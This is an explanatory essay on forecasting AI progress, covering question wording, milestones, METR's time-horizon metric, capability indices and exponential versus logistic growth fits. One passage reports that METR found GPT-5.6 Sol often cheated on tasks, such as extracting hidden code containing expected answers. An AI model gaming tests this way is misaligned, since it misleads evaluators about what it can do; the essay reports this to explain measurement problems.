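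To her credit, Cotra resolved the doubt against herself, but a forecaster with more to lose could have chosen the literal reading. Her other items show where arguments tend to start. Solving the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO was easy to score, because an outside body sets and marks the problems on a known date. It was unclear whether AI had organised a child's birthday party. Of the two AI models Cotra used to help with the scoring, one answered that AI had probably done it somewhere without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it hadn't. The wording of one item also changed. In January Cotra asked for a win rate at the game *Slay the Spire 2* comparable to a top player's, but in August she scored it against a top player with 50 hours of practice.

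Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions, so that one bad proxy matters less. This takes more resources, and forecasters can find it dull to answer near-identical questions. The questions also need different thresholds. Cotra set an easy threshold of a coherent four-minute film and a hard one of a festival-quality film of more than ten minutes, but later decided that they were too close together. If one breakthrough makes both films possible, the two questions provide little more evidence than one would.

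### Milestones that separate rival views

Even a perfectly worded question about AGI can't resolve until AGI arrives or the deadline passes. Sempere points out that some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. Rewards can also distort forecasts. If AI brings vast wealth, a prize for predicting it will be worth little, so forecasters who want a useful prize have a reason to bet against it.

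Forecasters therefore look for earlier milestones. A milestone is useful if it is likely on one view of AI's future and unlikely on a rival view. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2050, and both give a probability for each of three events happening by the end of 2028. The last two columns show the factor by which each outcome should shift a reader's relative trust in the two forecasters.

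| Event by the end of 2028 | 2030 view | 2050 view | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets a new record on a coding benchmark | 99% | 97% | almost no shift | 3 to 1 towards 2050 |
| AI organises a 100-guest wedding without human help | 60% | 15% | 4 to 1 towards 2030 | 2 to 1 towards 2050 |
| AI founds and runs a billion-dollar company | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 towards 2030 | almost no shift |

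The wedding is the best of the three milestones because the reader learns something whether or not it happens. Both forecasters expect the new record, so it will almost certainly happen and won't help the reader decide which of them to trust. The company would be striking evidence, but even on the 2030 view it probably won't exist in time.

Good milestones are hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Whether the groups mostly agreed on those questions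 or their errors balanced out, the scores don't show which group to trust about 2060.

One way to look for better milestones is to ask the people who disagree. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the panel's organisers have asked members to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. Someone who thinks a particular limitation will hold AI back until 2050 should be willing to predict that it will still exist in two years.

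Not everyone can offer such a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, took part in a series of debates in late 2021. Sempere notes that these didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets. Some of the views debated implied little about the next few years that the other side would dispute. Such a view could still be true, but its supporters can't build a track record for it in the meantime.

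### Judging a published forecast

A reader should be able to answer these questions from the text of a forecast alone:

1. What must AI be able to do, and does the forecast concern a first demonstration, a product on sale or an effect on the economy?
2. What observation would settle it, and does anyone have a reason to make that observation?
3. How much money, time, human help and special training may the AI have?
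4. Who decides, who takes over if they can't, and do they gain from one of the answers?
5. What is the deadline, and what happens if the evidence is missing or the test no longer exists?
6. What probability does the forecaster give? A claim that AI "could" do something by 2035 is compatible with any outcome.
7. Can readers still find the original wording, with its date and any later changes?
8. Would someone with a rival view have given a clearly different probability?

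Nobody can score a forecast that lacks a deadline or a probability. If only the test or the judge is missing, people may still agree on what happened, as they did about the IMO, but the forecaster is relying on luck for that agreement. A forecast that fails only the last question can go into a track record, but a good score on it won't help a reader choose between the rival views.

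## Choosing a measure of capability that stays comparable over time

To forecast how fast AI will improve, people need a scale on which they can compare a gain made in 2024 with one made in 2028. Most AI test results are the percentage of questions a model got right. These percentages work well enough for ranking models that took the same test, but they can't rise above 100, and this limit distorts the growth curve long before any model reaches 100.

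### How percentages distort growth

Suppose the odds of a model answering a test question correctly triple every year. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a score of 75%. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. Each tripling of the odds adds about 1.1 to the logit.

| Year | Odds | Logit | Score | Gain in points |
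|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 81 | −4.4 | 1.2% | |
| 1 | 1 to 27 | −3.3 | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | −1.1 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 | 75% | 25 |
| 6 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 15 |
| 7 | 27 to 1 | 3.3 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 8 | 81 to 1 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

The logit rises by the same amount every year, but the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In year 2, a forecaster who extended the latest gain of 6.4 points a year would expect the score to take another six years to reach 50%, but it takes only two. In year 5, the same method would predict a score of 100% in year 6, but the model never reaches 100%. Newspapers might report a breakthrough in year 4 and a plateau in year 7, although the logit kept rising at the same rate.

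*Benchmark saturation* happens when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which top scores have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024. That isn't evidence that AI stopped improving in 2024.

Plotting logits instead of percentages straightens the curve, but it doesn't help much near the ceiling. On a test with 500 questions, the step from year 7 to year 8 depends on 12 answers, and a few faulty questions could hide it. Logits also can't be compared between tests, since a gain of 1.1 on a school quiz isn't the same improvement as a gain of 1.1 on research mathematics. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need a scale like Celsius, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat, and that nobody has one for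 AI. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better it is.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Because an hour means the same thing in 2024 and 2028, METR can in principle add harder tasks as models improve without changing the scale.

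METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks in its test. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from looking up a fact to more than a day's work. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

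Next, METR runs the AI model six times on each task, and software marks each attempt as a success or failure. How long the AI takes doesn't matter. METR then fits a curve to the results:

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a is the model's logit on a one-minute task, and b is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the a and b that best match the model's successes and failures. At p = 0.5 the logit is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

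OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cites METR's horizons for it, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that a is about 4.01 and b about 0.565, and the formula then gives these chances of success:

| Human time | log₂(t) | Logit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.00 | 2.88 | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 4.64 | 1.39 | 80% |
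| 1 hour | 5.91 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 7.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8.91 | −1.02 | 26% |

The *80% time horizon* comes from the same curve. The logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so log₂(t) is (4.01 − 1.39)/0.565, or 4.64, which makes t about 25 minutes. This horizon is a better guide for someone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it. It is less than a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so a forecast of "a two-hour horizon" is of little use unless it states the success rate.

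Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate would give a time horizon of about 30 seconds. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

GPT-5's horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long GPT-5 can work. AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. GPT-5 has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already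 knew the project would probably need less time.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, replacing the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve. The curve rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's test is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

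On tasks held back from the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the straight line by all twelve measures used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. The flaw therefore affects estimates of how fast AI was improving a few years ago more than estimates of what it can do now.

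Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a good chart of ability with a misleading unit on its vertical axis.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. Measurement error therefore matters less for forecasts of the doubling time than for forecasts of when AI will reach a 40-hour horizon.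 ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The additions helped at first, lowering the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

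Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, a curve that crosses 50% success at one working day fits the data almost as well as one that crosses it at eight working days. In a progress report for that month, METR (2026) called the test "nearly saturated".

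Even METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 changed from the initial figure, which was about 14.5 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so it also changed the measured growth rate.

In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Most of that range turned out to be beyond what METR could reliably measure. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the 1.1 plot, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

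Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It didn't consider any of these figures robust. A bet on the model's horizon would have needed a rule for how to count cheating.

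METR published an updated test on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to evaluate public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on the updated test that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has found tasks that the best models still fail, but people have to judge the results on some of them.

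Time may also be a less reliable measure of difficulty for longer tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small fault, but they can often split a month-long project into pieces of a week or less. If AI can manage the pieces and the division of work, a month-long project may be hardly more difficult for it than a two-week one. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. If it did work, time horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in ability, much as they did between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between time and difficulty will stay the same for longer tasks.

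### Capabilities indices

A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that new tests can replace old ones as they saturate. Epoch AI publishes a major example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item-response theory, a set of methods that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch fits all these numbers together to match the known benchmark scores as closely as possible.

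Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Its logits are 2 and −2, so if both benchmarks have the same slope, the hard one is 4 units harder. A later model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, a logit of 0, which puts it 2 units above the earlier model. We can then predict that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark without running it. The easy benchmark alone would have shown only a ten-point gain.

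All this works only if at least one model has taken both tests. Time horizons are also appealing because they are measured in hours, so an employer can picture an AI that does a day's work. The index's scores, as Nguyen and Fithian note, have no such outside unit, so an employer can't picture what a 2-unit improvement over last year's AI means. Epoch could double every score and add 100 without changing any of the predictions.

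A high score also doesn't show how close a model is to doing a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Some forecasters convert index scores back into hours. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared the capability scores of 19 models with their METR horizons, and used the relationship to predict that Claude Mythos would have a horizon of 16 hours. Donahue published this forecast a month before METR's measurement, but METR didn't trust its own results beyond 16 hours, so its test could hardly have shown if the forecast was much too low.

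A conversion can also be accurate for METR's tasks and badly wrong for other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. But METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that horizons probably differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. The gap is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work, but it doesn't show that a forecast about METR's own test was wrong.

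### What the public data can support

To predict what AI will be able to do with a given amount of training compute, as Dana does, a forecaster needs compute and capability figures for the same models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast but found that the public data wouldn't support it without strong extra assumptions. Costa instead audited the data for 62 selected AI systems released up to August 2026.

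Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon in Costa's data. Most of the 27 closed systems lacked a compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Because the gaps aren't random, a line through the seven points would mostly describe older models from companies that disclosed more.

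Costa also found that METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results, or 73%. By a standard measure, the results are as concentrated as if fewer than two equally large sources had supplied them all. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of the audit possible. But if METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, every forecast based on them will contain the same error, and adding more METR results won't reveal it.

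The 62 systems are only a selection, so these percentages describe Costa's sample, not all AI testing. Companies may also have much better data of their own, but outsiders can't easily use it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Carrying a forecast across a change of test

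When one version of a test replaces another, a forecaster needs to know how scores on the two are related. In the simplest case, every horizon would change by the same factor. Growth rates would then stay the same, and the forecaster could convert a forecast by multiplying by that factor.

METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 changed its time-horizon estimates for existing models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

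Costa compared the seven models that METR had measured on both versions, fitting a line to their new horizons against their old ones on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so when the horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

Suppose someone predicted in 2025 that the best AI would reach a horizon of eight hours on version 1.0. Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a horizon of about one hour on both versions, and eight hours is three doublings above that. Three doublings on the old version correspond to about 3.6 on the new one, so the forecast converts to roughly 12 hours on version 1.1. The interval for the slope gives a range of 8.4 to 18 hours. If the best AI then reaches ten hours on version 1.1, it has passed the original number but not the converted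 one. The conversion is too uncertain to show which number is right, so a fair scorer would record the outcome as unclear.

A better link needs more *anchor systems*, models tested on both versions. Costa estimates that about 31 would be enough to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the seven. The anchors should cover the whole range of ability and come from different developers. Adding them later is hard because companies withdraw old models. METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1, and for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 it combined the old estimates with the new ones to continue the long trend. Open-weight models would make more durable anchors, since people can keep copies of them.

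The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. The slope was 0.976 in logits, close to a simple shift, but 1.312 in raw percentages. Someone looking only at the percentages might conclude that the relationship between the tests had changed shape, when most of the effect could come from the ceiling on scores. Six models are too few to settle this, and the tests also differ in content.

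Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by specifying the version of the test, the success rate and the rule for handling cheating in their resolution criteria. If someone replaces the test, the forecast could be resolved on the old version for as long as anyone runs it, declared void, or converted to the new test by a method stated beforehand. A forecaster who converts it should publish the old and new numbers together, to avoid the temptation to keep whichever looks better.

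These precautions can't fully solve the problem with METR's latest update. Forecasters can use models that METR has measured reliably on the old test to convert between the two versions, but only up to about 16 hours. Above that, they have to assume that the same relationship continues, and the forecasts that most need converting are in that range. The old test can show that a model has probably passed 16 hours, but it can't distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 40.

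## Fitting a growth curve and testing it on later data

Once forecasters have a scale, they can fit a curve to past results and extend it. For AI they mostly choose between an exponential curve, which never levels off, and a logistic curve, which does. In early 2026 researchers disagreed about which fits METR's time horizons, and models released since then have provided a test.

### Two curves that start alike

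A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. If the horizon is now H₀ and the doubling time is d, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

A logistic curve has a ceiling, K:

H(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t−m)/d))

Here m is the *inflection point*, the date when the horizon's monthly gain stops growing and starts to shrink. On that date the power of 2 equals 1, so the horizon is exactly half its ceiling. Long before m, the power of 2 is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as K · 2^((t−m)/d), an exponential with doubling time d.

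The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that have the same early doubling time. All figures are in minutes.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 200 | Logistic, ceiling 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 48 | 62 |
| 8 | 256 | 112 | 227 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 167 | 677 |

After four doubling times, the curves are still within 8% of one another. The exponential doesn't reach twice the height of the 200-minute logistic until the inflection point, when the logistic is halfway to its ceiling. METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR distrusts logistic fits to its data because, when all the data come from the early stretch, small differences between them can produce very different ceilings.

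### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours in late 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, 5 hours becomes 5 · 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, after one year and about 54 hours after two. With a doubling time of four months, it becomes 5 · 2³, or 40 hours, after one year and 320 hours after two.

The same formula also gives dates for longer horizons. A horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, is five doublings above 5 hours, so reaching it takes 35 months at the slower pace and 20 months at the faster one. If the true starting point was only 2.5 hours, one more doubling is needed, which adds seven or four months. An error in the starting level moves every later date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead someone forecasts.

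METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of its original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend may have accelerated. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so its method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

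But the estimate depends on where the line starts. In January 2026, METR published these doubling times for its first set of tasks and for version 1.1:

| Models released since | First suite | Version 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 or 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 or 17 times |

The 2019 figure for version 1.1 uses old estimates for the earliest models. Starting from 5 hours, a year's growth gives about 18 hours on the top row's trend and about 86 hours on the 2024 trend for version 1.1, and a forecaster could call either one METR's trend.

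### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had dismissed this kind of curve partly because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

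Part of the difference probably comes from how the two fits measured error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve minimises squared errors in minutes. Overestimating the first GPT-4's 5-minute horizon by a factor of two is then an error of 5 minutes, while doing the same for GPT-5 is an error of more than two hours. Their curve therefore follows the models since late 2024 most closely, and those models' horizons had been rising by a fairly steady number of minutes per month.

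They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, AI first improved because companies trained larger models on more data, until the cost became prohibitive. From September 2024, companies released "reasoning" models, which they had trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique tends to bring rapid gains at first and smaller ones later. Ge and colleagues put this into a two-part model:

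horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper also proves that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last inflection point, and then levels off.

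If that is how AI progresses, a straight line on METR's chart reflects a series of separate inventions, and anyone who extends it assumes that the next invention will arrive on time. The many breakthroughs of the past decade make this assumption reasonable, but another isn't guaranteed. Ge and colleagues said they weren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth plausible, and urged people to check the competing models as new data came in.

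### Testing the plateau

Their inflection date implies a rough ceiling. On METR's first suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, and doubling that puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

Version 1.1 of the suite gave recent models longer horizons, so the ceiling has to rise too. With o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. Costa's conversion between the two suites gives about 4.4 hours. The table uses the higher figure, which favours the plateau forecast.

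| Model | Suite | Horizon (95% interval) | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | first | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | version 1.1 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | 5.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | version 1.1 | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | version 1.1 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | unknown |

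METR published the first of these results in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's 15 models didn't include Opus 4.5. On the first suite, Opus 4.5 scored well above the ceiling, though its wide interval included the ceiling. On version 1.1, it scored almost exactly at the ceiling. Its results alone therefore couldn't settle the dispute.

Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence. The lower end of its interval is about level with the ceiling, and its central estimate is more than twice the ceiling. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried other reasonable curve shapes, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. That would leave Opus 4.6 at nearly 8 hours. Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the horizon by about 30%. METR couldn't rule out a 60% reduction,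 to 4.8 hours, but that was the extreme end of a very uncertain estimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result adds less evidence than it seems to, because a flaw in the tasks would affect both models' results. METR (2026) also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. The November test is more helpful because it includes much longer tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon on that test was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By then the simple logistic curve had clearly failed to describe progress on METR's tasks.

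The two-part model takes longer to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, which would grow to about 5.5 hours by the reasoning curve's inflection point in June if it doubled every seven months. If base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the total can at most roughly double afterwards, to about 11 hours on the first suite or perhaps 18 on version 1.1. A working week is about twice the higher figure. The comparison is loose because the November suite differs from both, but the model did not predict a doubling time of 3.6 months for late 2026.

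Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there wasn't another breakthrough, so they could reply that AI companies must have found one. That may be true, but because they didn't specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough, they could use this defence whatever happened.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

*In-sample fit* is how closely a curve matches the data used to draw it. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a much better in-sample fit than METR's exponential. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, so its typical error was about 5 minutes rather than about 18.

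But Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve to make this kind of error small, and METR hadn't chosen its line that way. They also tried a version of the two-part model with exponential curves, and its error was 2,875, eight times that of METR's simple exponential. METR's curve is a special case of that version, with γ₂ set to zero, so if they had fitted both to minimise squared error in minutes, the more flexible model could not have done noticeably worse. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the curves were fitted and is weak evidence about which one describes AI progress. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their models have more parameters.

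Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to old data, partly by following its noise. METR found an example when it compared ways of estimating horizons by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the other tasks. Its standard method gives each AI model its own slope, the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. A single slope shared by all the models is less flexible, but it predicted best. Because the test left out tasks rather than dates, it doesn't show which method best predicts later results, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

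### Running a backtest

In a *backtest*, a forecaster fits a method to data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what came later. The forecaster should choose the type of curve, the measure of error and the first year of data before looking at the later results. The data should be the figures people had at the time, since METR has revised its old estimates. Repeating the test from several cut-off dates helps, because a single success could be luck. Including a baseline such as "no change" also helps.

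Suppose it is late February 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 56 minutes, has just been released. For simplicity, we extend the trend from that one model instead of from a fitted line, and use only the first suite. The forecasts and results are in minutes.

| Model | Released | No change | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 56 | 66 | 75 | 94 |
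| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 56 | 95 | 142 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 56 | 134 | 258 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 56 | 136 | 265 | 289 |
| Typical miss | | factor of 2.8 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.2 | |

Both trends were much more accurate than a forecast of "no change". The seven-month trend was too low every time, and the four-month trend missed by less on average. But only the seven-month column is close to a fair backtest, because METR published that doubling time in March 2025, before any of these four models came out. We chose four months knowing how 2025 went. Choosing a doubling time that way, like trying 20 and reporting the best one, only fits the data again and doesn't test a forecast.

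The last two models also show why a backtest needs more than one result. They came out within days of each other, but one had a horizon two-thirds longer than the other. Someone who stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have concluded that a four-month doubling time was much too short.

A proper backtest of Ge and colleagues' curve would similarly involve refitting it to the models available in, say, mid-2024 and checking its forecast for 2025. There were few models then, all on the early part of the curve, so the estimated ceiling would probably have been little more than a guess.

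### When the trend itself changes

Neither curve allows for what seems to have happened in 2024, when the pace of growth increased. On an exponential curve the percentage growth per month is constant, and on a logistic curve it only falls. A forecaster who fits either one to data from both before and after the change gets a compromise between two periods, and extending it gives a forecast that is too low. (Some curves have a growth rate that keeps rising, and these matter most for take-off.)

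Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the nearly flat stretch of METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes, most of which the best models crossed during 2024. That stretch can't explain the growth since then. On version 1.1, the longest horizon rose from about 1 hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 97 days. Even with the lower figure for Opus 4.6, which comes from private tasks only, it doubled about every four months.

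The change was much harder to recognise at the time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 reached just over 2 hours. With so few models, the faster pace could have been a lasting change, noise, or a temporary boost from reasoning. Todd's compromise between the old and new trends was reasonable given that uncertainty, even though horizons grew faster than it predicted.

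Forecasters can also react too strongly to one new result. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend (somewhat less than 20) in case growth had sped up. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November, the best models were at about a working week on METR's new test. The old and new test suites differ, and Cotra's later guess may still prove right, but the 24-hour forecast now looks closer to correct than it did in March.

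One remedy is to give each possibility a probability. Suppose a forecaster starts from 5 hours and thinks a seven-month and a four-month doubling time equally likely. The forecast for a year later should then have outcomes clustered around 16 hours and around 40 hours. A single estimate of 26 hours, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, would be a poor summary unless the forecaster also gave a wide interval. As new models come out, the forecaster can shift probability towards whichever doubling time predicted them better.

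### What a real slowdown would look like

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours and the horizon is currently doubling every four months. If growth is exponential, the horizon will keep doubling at that rate. If growth is instead logistic and now at its inflection point, the horizon will level off at 80 hours.

| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
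| 4 | 80 hours | 64 hours |
| 8 | 160 hours | 75 hours |
| 12 | 320 hours | 79 hours |

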